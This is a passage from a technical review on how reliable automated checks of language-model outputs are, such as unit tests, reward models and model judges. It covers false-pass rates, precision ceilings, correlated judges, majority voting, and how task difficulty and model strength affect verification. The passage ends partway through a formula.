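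The best number of attempts depends on the model. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of false passes rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number was much higher when C was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find an intuitive reason for this. They also had no evidence about C in real deployments, so "at most five" is a result for one benchmark and one assumed value of C.

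The underlying pattern does appear elsewhere. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. At smaller budgets, every answer had failed. Human experts re-examined the passing answers and judged 28% of them wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35% at three or four attempts, and 49% at five to eight. Two language models used as judges found far fewer errors, but the share they judged wrong also rose with the number of attempts.

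### Checks that give a score

Many checks return a score, and the developer chooses the pass mark, which is the lowest score that counts as a pass. Each pass mark has its own TPR and FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for all possible marks gives the *ROC curve*. The top right corner of the curve is the most lenient mark, which every output passes, and marks get stricter towards the bottom left.

This lets the developer exceed the ceiling, since a stricter mark can have a higher ratio of TPR to FPR. Suppose a scored check has the example test's rates at one mark, but at a stricter mark it passes 30% of correct programs and 0.5% of incorrect ones. The ratio rises from 9 to 60 and the ceiling from 50% to 87%, but the developer must sample an average of 29 programs to get one that passes, compared with between five and six at the looser mark. Another check might have the same rates at the looser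 mark but a ratio of 9 at every stricter one. Raising the mark on that check would require more sampling without raising the ceiling.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for any one question, the base rate and the ROC curve are all one needs to know to predict the accuracy of two common methods. In *rejection sampling*, the developer draws outputs until one reaches the pass mark. In *best-of-N*, the developer draws N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. As the budget grows, both methods approach

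slope × p / (slope × p + 1 − p)

where "slope" is the steepness of the ROC curve at its bottom left end, meaning the ratio of TPR to FPR for extremely strict marks. If some mark passes a few correct outputs and no incorrect ones, the limit is 100%. On the way there, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of outputs, provided the curve is concave (it only ever gets flatter from left to right).

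With small budgets, accuracy depends on the opposite end of the curve, where lenient pass marks remove only the worst outputs. The two ends are largely unrelated. Dorner and colleagues proved that, even for concave curves, the same results at a small budget can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy as the budget grows. They saw a version of this on GSM8K with answers from a small Qwen model, where a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same accuracy at small budgets but clearly different accuracy at larger ones. A developer who compares two judges using best-of-2 may therefore pick the wrong one for best-of-100.

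When N is large, best-of-N nearly always chooses an output from the very top of the score range. Iyengar proved that accuracy then approaches the precision in the top score band, which may be higher or lower than the average precision of all passing outputs. Suppose 80% of passing outputs are correct, but a few wrong outputs contain a trick that earns a perfect score, so only 30% of perfect scorers are correct. The accuracy of best-of-N would be high at first and then fall towards 30%. Dorner and colleagues showed that such a decline can happen only if the ROC curve isn't concave.

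In practice, picking the answer with the highest score can work better or worse than relying on a judge's verdict. Iyengar compared language-model judges with Weaver, a system that combines many weak checks into one score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

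### Adding independent checks

The other option is to make each output pass several checks. If their errors are independent given whether the output is correct, every pass multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. Aksu calls this the odds law. With the example test and others just as good, the odds of correctness go from 1/9 to 1, then 9, then 81, so precision goes from 10% to 50%, 90% and 98.8%. Reaching 95% takes three checks. In general, the number of checks k needed for a target precision r is

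k ≥ [log(r/(1 − r)) + log((1 − p)/p)] / log(TPR/FPR)

For the example this gives 2.3, which rounds up to three checks. The numerator is the distance between the starting odds and the target odds, and the denominator is how far one pass moves the odds. Because these distances are logarithmic, a much higher target requires only a few more checks. Five such checks would raise precision to 99.98%.

When TPR equals FPR, as with Hou's 50% flips, the denominator is zero and no number of checks is enough. When TPR is only slightly higher than FPR, the developer needs a great many checks but can still reach any target. When TPR is lower than FPR, the developer can swap the verdicts, as with a single check.

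Extra checks also reject more correct programs. Only 73% of correct programs pass all three, and the developer has to draw about 14 programs to get one that does. Putting the combined rates into S_N shows when that is worthwhile:

| Attempts | Correct program, one check | Correct program, three checks | Wrong program, one check | Wrong program, three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7% | 9% | 0.1% |
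| 5 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 49% | 77% | 49% | 1.0% |

The two extra checks help with any number of attempts if wrong programs are a concern, but only with more than five attempts if all that matters is the number of correct programs.

### Checks that share blind spots

The odds law breaks down when some wrong outputs are more likely to pass than others. Suppose that of the 900 incorrect programs, 45 contain a bug that none of the checks can detect, and the other 855 each have about a 5% chance of passing any given check. Each check still has an FPR of 10% when measured alone. As before, a correct program passes each check independently with probability 0.9.

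| Checks passed | Correct programs left | Incorrect left, independent errors | Precision | Incorrect left, shared blind spot | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90% | 47 | 63% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.9 | 98.8% | 45 | 62% |
| 5 | 59 | 0.009 | 99.98% | 45 | 57% |

The second check removes nearly all of the incorrect programs that can be removed. Further checks reject correct programs but none of the 45, so precision falls.

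*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives the general theory. The probability α that a wrong output passes a check varies from output to output. The share of wrong outputs that pass k checks is then the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the kth power of the average α. Outputs with a low α fail early, so later checks are applied mostly to outputs with a high α. Each additional check therefore provides less evidence than the one before, and the odds law is accurate only for the first.

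Han gives an example in which the base rate is 0.5, the checks pass every correct output, their average FPR is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, the odds law predicts a precision of 99.8%, but the true precision is 95.3%, so errors are about 20 times as common as predicted. After ten checks, they are about 3,000 times as common as predicted. Each added check would cut the remaining error by a constant factor if errors were independent, but in Han's example, cutting it by about two thirds eventually requires doubling the number of checks.

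If a share m of wrong outputs passes every check, precision can't exceed p/(p + (1 − p) × m), even when the checks never reject a correct output. In the table above, m is 5%, which puts the limit at 69%. Precision stays below that limit because correct programs sometimes fail. In Han's own example, the checks pass 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying between outputs. Precision peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with twenty, while the odds law predicts close to 100%.

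False rejections seem to lower precision even when a system generates a new output after every rejection, although Han writes that they only add time. The ceiling a/s contains TPR, so checks that reject correct outputs lower it however often the system tries again. In the table above, someone who keeps generating until a program passes five checks gets a correct one 57% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who requires only two.

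Han's results are proofs and simulations, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how correlated real checks are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

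Such correlations are commonly summarized by the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Kohli's nine judges have 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure, 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge set-ups that checked product data for online shops. The correlation there was 0.53 between set-ups using the same model family and 0.34 between set-ups using different families, so changing the family reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

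The effective number measures how much the share of votes fluctuates, not how accurate the verdict is. Kohli's panel and the panel in *SynthAVE* had nearly equal effective numbers, but the *SynthAVE* panel beat all of its members, while Kohli's did about as well as its best single member on one data set (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%).

Han advises looking for different kinds of check, such as a model from another family, a tool that runs the code, or an outside source of evidence, instead of adding more of the same. Aksu proves that checks working from the same evidence can't together do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Han also suggests measuring the correlation before adding more checks, by collecting two verdicts on each of the generator's own wrong outputs. Finding the limit on precision is much harder. In one of Han's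 simulations, five verdicts per output could hardly distinguish a 10% share of wrong outputs that always pass from a 10% share that pass 97% of the time, even though the limit was 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. It took 50 verdicts to tell them apart.

### Taking a majority of repeated calls

Developers who use language models as judges often ask several times and follow the majority, instead of requiring every call to pass, so that one stray rejection doesn't eliminate a correct answer. But a majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. An answer that passes a single call with probability 0.75 passes a majority of three with probability 0.84, and an answer that passes a single call with probability 0.25 passes the majority with probability 0.16. A wrong answer that convinces most judges is therefore more likely to pass when more of them are asked.

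Let T_k and F_k be the TPR and FPR of a majority of k calls, where k is odd. The precision ceiling with k calls is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × F_k/T_k)

This falls when F_k/T_k rises. Iyengar's condition follows directly: compared with a single call, a majority of k calls lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

In words, the vote must raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. The base rate cancels out, so for a given task the direction of the effect is the same whether correct answers are common or rare.

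A rise in the false-pass rate (FPR) doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling. In two of Iyengar's invented cases, the base rate is 0.4, 60% of wrong answers pass a call with probability 0.75, and the other wrong answers pass with probability 0.05. Voting over very many calls raises FPR from 0.47 to 0.60 in both cases. In the first, 90% of correct answers always pass and the others never do, so TPR stays at 0.9 and the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. In the second, every correct answer passes a call with probability 0.6, so voting raises TPR from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

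Iyengar then tested the condition on the eight language-model judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026, so the condition narrowly held. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. But the average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and actual success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra calls there were closer to useless than harmful.

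More checks helped on GPQA. Nine calls multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of correct answers by 1.07. This raised the ceiling on success for 86% of the questions, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The gain grows with the number of candidates because success gets closer to the ceiling as sampling continues, so raising the ceiling matters more.

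Even on GPQA, always making nine judge calls per answer worked poorly on a fixed budget. When a judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer, this gave a success rate 3.8 percentage points below that of the best available split between answers and calls, while always making one call gave a rate 2.6 points below it.

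## Why the false-pass rate changes from task to task

In the conditions so far, a check's true-pass and false-pass rates are fixed and only the base rate varies. In practice, a test that rarely passes wrong programs on easy tasks may often pass them on hard ones, and the rates also depend on which model wrote the programs. A check can therefore meet a threshold on a whole pool of tasks but miss it badly on the hard ones.

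Suppose half of a developer's tasks are easy and half are hard. The model solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The test passes 90% of correct programs everywhere, but it passes 5% of wrong programs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. With 1,000 programs of each kind, the results are:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 900 | 50 | 950 |
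| Incorrect programs | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| Correct programs that pass | 810 | 45 | 855 |
| Incorrect programs that pass | 5 | 285 | 290 |
| Base rate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 30% | 27.6% |
| Even-odds threshold | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 99% | 14% | 75% |

Over all tasks, the base rate is twice the even-odds threshold, and three quarters of the passing programs are correct. On hard tasks, the base rate is a fifth of the threshold, and only about one in seven passing programs is correct. The test does best on the easy tasks, where 90% of the programs were correct before any testing.

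Most of this gap comes from the base rate. If the test had the same false-pass rate of 27.6% on every task, precision would still be 97% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. Cutting the rate on hard tasks to 5% would raise precision there to only 49%.

The pooled false-pass rate is close to the rate on hard tasks because 950 of the 1,050 wrong programs come from them. Averaging over tasks instead of wrong programs gives 17.5%. The pooled rate also depends on the model. If a weaker model solved only 30% of the easy tasks, a larger share of its wrong programs would come from those tasks, and the same test would have a pooled false-pass rate of 19%.

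### Telling tasks apart instead of outputs

A check that passes every program for an easy task and fails every program for a hard one would pass 900 of the 950 correct programs in the table and 100 of the 1,050 incorrect ones. Its margin J would be 0.85, higher than the 0.8 of the example test in the opening section. But all programs for the same task would get the same result, so the check couldn't help choose between them.

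A milder form of this appears in real data. Iyengar examined a language model that scores patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.79 when the correct and incorrect patches could come from different issues and 0.75 when both came from the same issue. The model tended to give higher scores to all patches for issues that the agent often solved (correlation 0.59). This helps it rank a correct patch for an easy issue above a wrong patch for a hard one, but doesn't help it compare patches for the same issue.

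A developer choosing among several patches for one issue needs the within-task figure. The pooled figure is more relevant to someone deciding which issues' patches to merge without review, because it helps to know which issues are easy.

Pooled rates can also give bad forecasts. Iyengar used them to predict the gain from nine judge calls on GPQA and got 3.7 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and 10.0 with 64. The actual gains were 1.2 and 4.8. Keeping each task's own rates brought the predictions within 0.2 points of the actual gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a planner that used pooled rates to choose pass marks ended up 2.4 points below the best possible choice on average, compared with 0.3 points for one that let the rates vary by issue.

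### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a higher "false positive rate" on HumanEval and MBPP. Iyengar reanalysed the programs they released and found what seems to be the opposite, that the false-pass rate rises with the model's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP, and the false-pass rate also rose with accuracy across three models on CodeContests.

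The two studies measured different quantities, although Iyengar calls this a replication. Stroebl and colleagues measured what fraction of the programs that passed the original tests failed a stricter suite, which is one minus precision. Iyengar measured what fraction of wrong programs passed. Both trends can hold because stronger models also write more correct programs.

For example, Iyengar's false-pass rates are 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and every correct program passes. If each model writes 1,000 programs, 100 correct and about 14 wrong programs from the weak model pass, so 12% of its passes are false. From the strong model, 850 correct and about 47 wrong programs pass, so only 5% of its passes are false. A developer who applied the weak model's false-pass rate to the strong model would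 expect about 2 false passes instead of 47.

Poor tests on certain tasks account for much of the pattern Stroebl and colleagues saw. The pattern was stronger when they kept only tasks whose tests had a precision below 90%, which left 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. In one example of inadequate tests, a task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program by CodeGen also rounds them down to whole numbers. The program passes because the original tests contain only whole numbers.

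Part of Iyengar's correlation could come from the mix of tasks, as with the weaker model in the worked example. Iyengar used per-task rates, which should remove most of this effect. But if a model always solves a task, it produces no wrong programs and so has no false-pass rate for that task. A strong model's average may therefore cover fewer and harder tasks.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, controlled for this in a study of language-model judges. They used 15 models both to answer questions and to judge answers, on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. To compare false-pass rates, they kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer from each model for each problem. On mathematics, a judge based on Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83%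 of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Correct answers from stronger models were accepted only slightly more often than those from weaker models.

A pass can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1.2 when the false-pass rate is 83%, and by at most about 3.1 when it is 32%. Case studies suggest that the rate varies because strong models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, while weak models contradict themselves in ways that a judge can spot.

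Filtering answers with a judge can therefore help a weaker model more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Filtering improved the strongest models only slightly.

When a check returns a score, a larger model's wrong answers may pass more often because of where the developer sets the pass mark. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate mark for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers apparently scored higher whether they were right or wrong.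 This comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark. Setting separate marks also requires labelled answers from each model, and it isn't possible with unit tests, which have no adjustable pass mark.

### Difficulty and the rejection of correct answers

Zhou and colleagues also sorted problems by difficulty, measured by the average success rate of all 15 models. Judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the false-pass rate showed no clear trend. Judges often seem to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, so they are more likely to reject a correct one.

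Error rates can differ greatly between tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If the test in the worked example also rejected 49% of correct programs on hard tasks, its precision there would drop from 14% to about 8%.

A better judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for strong models, a margin of only 0.3. On hard problems of reasoning in ordinary language, it was below 0.5, so the margin was negative and a pass was evidence that the answer was wrong. The same judges were useful on average,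 so anyone relying on their pooled rates would mistake a pass on these problems for evidence that the answer was correct.

The relation between task difficulty and false passes seems to vary between checks. The worked example assumes more false passes on hard tasks. But Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern for judges, and the SWE-bench patch judge that Iyengar studied was more lenient on easy issues. It would be risky to assume a direction without measuring it.

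### Passes that took many attempts

As the previous section showed, passes on later attempts are less trustworthy because the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard. In the worked example, precision falls from 75% on the first attempt to 27% on the third.

Rao and colleagues derived a version of this result for mathematics problems. Their check passes every correct answer and has a fixed false-pass rate ε. If a share α of the answers is correct, the share that passes is α + (1 − α)ε. Now take a problem where one answer in N passes. Setting the pass share to 1/N and solving for α gives

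share of passes that are false = (N − 1) × ε/(1 − ε)

for N up to 1/ε, at which point every pass is false. With ε = 0.1, 11% of passes are false when one answer in two passes, and 33% when one in four does. The false-pass rate hasn't changed. A low pass rate simply implies that few of the answers are correct.

This section shows the share of passing answers that the human experts and the two language-model judges each judged wrong. The experts' verdicts are the ones from the previous section.

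| Evaluator | 2 attempts needed | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The human figures rise much more slowly than the formula implies. A value of ε that matched the 28% at two attempts would give 84% at four. One likely reason is that the number of attempts is a noisy measure of difficulty, since some problems took four attempts only through bad luck.

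The human figures also show that a second check might add little. If the experts were right, Qwen2.5-72B missed at least 74% of the false passes in the last column and the other model missed at least half, even if every answer the models flagged was wrong.

### Measured rates for test suites

The average false-pass rate can be far from the rate on most tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured false-pass rates separately for 257 competitive programming problems, using correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted. The mean was 8.27%, but the median was 0.60%. On 43 problems, the tests passed more than 20% of the wrong programs.

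The researchers then had a language model write code that generates new test inputs. To get the expected outputs, they ran verified human solutions on those inputs and kept the results when at least two solutions agreed.

| | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false-pass rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Median false-pass rate | 0.60% | 0% |
| Problems with a rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
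| Problems with a rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Mean true-pass rate | 99.99% | 89.98% |

On a problem with these average rates, the added tests would lower the margin J from 0.92 to 0.88. At a base rate of 0.1, they would still raise precision from 57% to 83%, because precision at low base rates depends mostly on the false-pass rate.

The loss of correct programs was as uneven as the gain. On 123 problems the true-pass rate didn't drop, but on 34 it fell by more than 25 percentage points, and on 20 of those by more than 50. On one problem, the false-pass rate fell from 53% to 5% with no loss of correct programs. On another it fell from 41% to 3%, but only a quarter of the supposedly correct programs still passed.

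For one problem, manual inspection showed that a new test had exposed real bugs in programs labeled "correct". For others, the new tests were too slow or broke the problem's own rules. Since some of the rejected programs were in fact incorrect, the true-pass rate was probably somewhat higher than 90%, though the data don't show by how much.

Chambon and colleagues addressed this variation separately for each problem. They removed new tests that too many correct programs failed, then dropped any problem where more than 5% of the wrong programs still passed or more than 25% of the correct ones had been lost. This filtering makes the error rates more uniform across the remaining tasks, but they acknowledge that it can also leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already good. All of these rates describe people's mistakes, and a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

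### Measured rates for answer matchers and model judges

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several other kinds of check. The last column adds the even-odds threshold that each pair of rates implies.

| Check | Wrong outputs passed | Correct outputs failed | Even-odds threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.29 |
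| AceMath-7B reward model, partly artificial answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.03 |
| Weak judge, medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.10 |
| Weak judge, science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.17 |

The reward model rejects far more correct answers than the MATH-500 judge does, but its passes are probably right even at much lower base rates. Its measured false-pass rate may be too low, because the researchers made the wrong answers by artificial corruption. For the grading criteria, the verdict of a panel of stronger models served as the truth.

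The same kind of check can perform very differently on different subjects. Rule-based matchers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms. A judge's false-pass rate also depends on the kind of wrong answer. When the answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time.

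The reference standard can also be wrong. According to one study in the review, MBPP's original tests pass 15.3% of the programs that a stricter suite rejects, an apparent false-pass rate. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. If the stricter suite correctly rejected all the others, the original tests' false-pass rate was closer to 8%.

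## Judging outputs with checks that may themselves be wrong

Nearly every correct program passes a good test suite, so a developer can reject any program that fails. This rule stops working when a model writes the tests, because a correct program fails every test that expects a wrong answer. If 30% of a model's tests are correct, a correct program passes 16 of them in a row with probability 0.3¹⁶, or about 4 in a billion. The usual alternative is to keep the program that passes the most tests. That helps only if correct programs tend to pass more tests than incorrect ones, which depends mainly on how many of the tests are correct.

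### The minimum share of correct checks

Suppose a model writes 100 tests for a task, and 30 are correct. An incorrect program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. These CodeGen values, which Chen and colleagues used in 2024, are dated but make a convenient example.

| | Passes on 30 correct tests | Passes on 70 incorrect tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 30 | 0 | 30 |
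| Incorrect program, on average | 12 | 7 | 19 |

In general, a correct output passes a random check from the pool with probability t, because it passes every correct check and fails every incorrect one. An incorrect output passes a random check with probability t × e₁ + (1 − t) × e₀. These two probabilities are the true-pass and false-pass rates of a random check, and the margin is the difference between them:

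J = t × (1 − e₁) − (1 − t) × e₀

The first term is the share of checks that are correct and catch the incorrect output. The second is the share that are incorrect and pass it anyway. In the example, 18 tests favour the correct program and 7 favour the incorrect one, so J is 0.11. Setting J above zero and solving for t gives the minimum share of correct checks:

t > t* = e₀ / (1 − e₁ + e₀)

In the example, t* is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. If only 10 of the 100 tests were correct, a correct program would pass 10 and an incorrect one would pass 4 + 9 = 13. J would be −0.03, and the program with the most passes would tend to be incorrect.

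This condition doesn't depend on the base rate p. With these error rates, a pool in which 10% of the tests are correct favours incorrect programs, whether 1% or 90% of the programs are correct. The base rate determined whether an output that passed a fixed check was probably right, while the share of correct checks determines whether a pass is evidence for or against the output.

In the toy matrix from the opening section, e₁ = 0.5 and e₀ = 0.75, so the threshold t* is 0.6. Three of the five tests are correct, which is exactly that fraction. This is why the correct programs passed three tests each and the incorrect ones also averaged three.

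A higher share of correct checks doesn't help if the extra checks are trivial. Suppose the model adds 50 correct tests that every program passes. The share of correct tests rises from 30% to 53%, but the correct program still leads by 11 tests. In the formula, e₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.775, which raises t* to 0.31. Wang and colleagues' two reward schemes show the difference. Using the error rates in the opening section, t* is 0.20 when tests are rewarded only for being correct and 0.13 when they are rewarded for the margin.

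### How many checks it takes

A positive margin only means that correct outputs pass more checks on average. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proved that this average advantage produces a reliable ranking when the number of checks, m, is large enough. Their proof compares one correct output with one incorrect output. On each check, the correct output's lead grows by one point with probability t × (1 − e₁), shrinks by one point with probability (1 − t) × e₀, and otherwise stays the same. The average change per check is the margin, which they call μ.

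By the law of large numbers, the correct output's lead divided by m settles at μ as m grows. The probability that the correct output is ahead therefore approaches 1 if μ is positive, one half if μ is zero, and 0 if μ is negative. For a positive μ, they also prove that this probability is at least

1 − exp(−μ² × m / 8)

The next table shows the results for the example's error rates and three shares of correct checks. Each cell gives the probability that the correct output is ahead, then the probability that the incorrect one is ahead. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

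| Number of checks | t = 0.30 (J = 0.11) | t = 0.143 (J = 0) | t = 0.10 (J = −0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 7% | 9% / 9% | 6% / 9% |
| 16 | 74% / 12% | 38% / 38% | 25% / 49% |
| 100 | 98% / 1% | 45% / 45% | 18% / 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% / under 0.1% | 48% / 48% | 1% / 99% |

In the last column, a developer who responds to poor results by generating more tests makes the selection worse, whereas the fixed checks in the earlier sections could merely add too little information to be worth running.

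At t = 0.3, a normal approximation gives about 53 checks for a 95% chance of ranking the pair correctly, or around 60 if a tie counts as a failure. The bound of Wang and colleagues needs about 2,000 checks to guarantee 95%. Part of the difference comes from a loose constant, since Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, prove a similar bound with 2 in place of 8, which lowers the number to about 500. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which both proofs use and which allows for the widest possible fluctuations. In the example, the lead fluctuates much less because three quarters of the checks give both outputs the same verdict.

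The required number of checks grows roughly as 1/μ², where μ is the margin, so halving a small margin requires about four times as many checks.

A test that is certainly correct puts the correct program ahead with probability 1 − e₁, or 60% in the example, and otherwise the programs tie. It takes eight generated tests to reach the same 60%, and they put the incorrect program ahead 15% of the time.

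Because t is the long-run share of correct tests, a small pool may contain a lower share by chance. Chen and colleagues had already published a version of the condition in 2024 that uses the actual numbers of correct and incorrect tests. Counting passes favours a correct program if the number of correct tests times 1 − e₁ exceeds the number of incorrect tests times e₀. With 16 tests and t = 0.3, about one pool in ten has two or fewer correct tests and falls below the threshold, even though t is twice the threshold.

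The discussion so far compares one correct output with one incorrect output. When a pool contains many incorrect outputs, one of them may score well by chance, so ranking a single pair well doesn't guarantee a good final choice.

### From pass counts to probabilities

In *CoSPlay*, Hu and colleagues ask how likely an output is to be correct after it has passed s out of m checks. Let q₁ be the probability that a correct output passes a random check, which is t, and let q₀ be the same probability for an incorrect output. If the results are independent given whether the output is correct, Bayes' rule gives

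odds after = odds before × (q₁/q₀)ˢ × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ᵐ⁻ˢ

Every pass multiplies the odds by the first ratio and every fail by the second. In the example, q₁ is 0.30 and q₀ is 0.19, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1.58 and a fail by 0.86.

The proof then shows that the probability of correctness rises with each additional pass if q₁ > q₀, stays the same if q₁ = q₀, and falls if q₁ < q₀. The printed theorem mistakenly assigns the falling case to q₁ = q₀. Since q₁ exceeds q₀ exactly when t exceeds t*, these three cases match those in the table above.

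Here is the probability that an output is correct after 16 checks, at a base rate of 0.2:

| Checks passed | t = 0.30 | t = 0.143 | t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| 8 | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| 12 | 97% | 20% | 1% |

At t = 0.3, a program that passes eight of the 16 tests is probably correct, since even a correct program passes only about five on average. Hu and colleagues also prove that, as the number of checks grows, a fixed pass rate between q₀ and q₁ separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. Here that rate is 24%, so a program that passes clearly more than 24% of a very large pool of these tests is almost certainly correct, even if it fails most of them.

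The base rate still determines how many passes are enough. At a base rate of 0.2, a program needs to pass seven of the 16 tests to be more likely right than wrong. At 0.02, it needs to pass 11. Even at a low base rate, each pass raises the probability that the program is right.

A developer who knew that t was below t* could in principle keep the program with the fewest passes, much as one can swap the verdicts of a single check with a negative margin. In practice, this would often select a program that crashes on every input, since such a program passes nothing. The formulas don't capture this problem because they treat all incorrect programs alike, whereas real ones range from nearly right to useless.

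### When wrong answers coincide

The threshold depends heavily on e₀, and so on how often a wrong program and a wrong test give the same answer. Some simple assumptions about how often this happens lead to simple thresholds. The results below follow from the formula for t* and are not based on measurements.

Suppose each input has k possible answers, of which one is right. An incorrect program gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − e₁, and an incorrect test always expects one. If wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 possibilities, the two agree with probability 1/(k − 1), so e₀ = (1 − e₁)/(k − 1). Substituting this into the formula gives

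t* = 1/k

The value of e₁ cancels out. Since 1/k is also the accuracy of random guessing, the tests only need to expect the right answer more often than random guesses would. The threshold is one half for yes/no tasks, a quarter for tasks with four options, and 0.1% when the answer could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. A model whose tests are 30% correct is therefore far above the threshold on most numerical tasks and well below it on yes/no tasks. (On yes/no tasks, someone who knew the tests were only 30% correct could reverse every expected answer and have tests that were 70% correct.)

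In practice, some wrong answers are much more likely than others. If two wrong answers to the same input agree with probability c, the threshold becomes c/(1 + c). In the CodeGen example, c is 1/6, so the threshold is 1/7, the same as for a task with seven equally likely answers.

A shared misreading of the task is worse. Suppose one program and 13 of the 70 incorrect tests in the example rest on the same misreading. The program passes all 13, about 6 of the other incorrect tests, and 12 of the correct ones, for a total of 31, compared with 30 for a correct program. Just 13 tests out of 100 are enough to put this program level with the correct ones or slightly ahead. Other incorrect programs still pass about 19, so the average e₀ may hardly change. A developer could measure a comfortable average margin and still choose the program that shares the tests' misreading.

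If every incorrect test came from the program's own misreading, e₀ would be 1 for that program. With e₁ still at 0.4, t* would rise from 0.143 to 0.625.

### The worst case for incorrect tests

Shi and colleagues use a condition that amounts to assuming this worst case everywhere. They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write unit tests, and they wanted to know how reliable the tests had to be. In their analysis, an incorrect program fails only if a test both reaches the fault and expects the right answer. An incorrect program therefore passes every incorrect test, which means e₀ = 1. If a correct test exposes the fault with probability s, then e₁ = 1 − s and the formula gives

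t* = 1/(1 + s)

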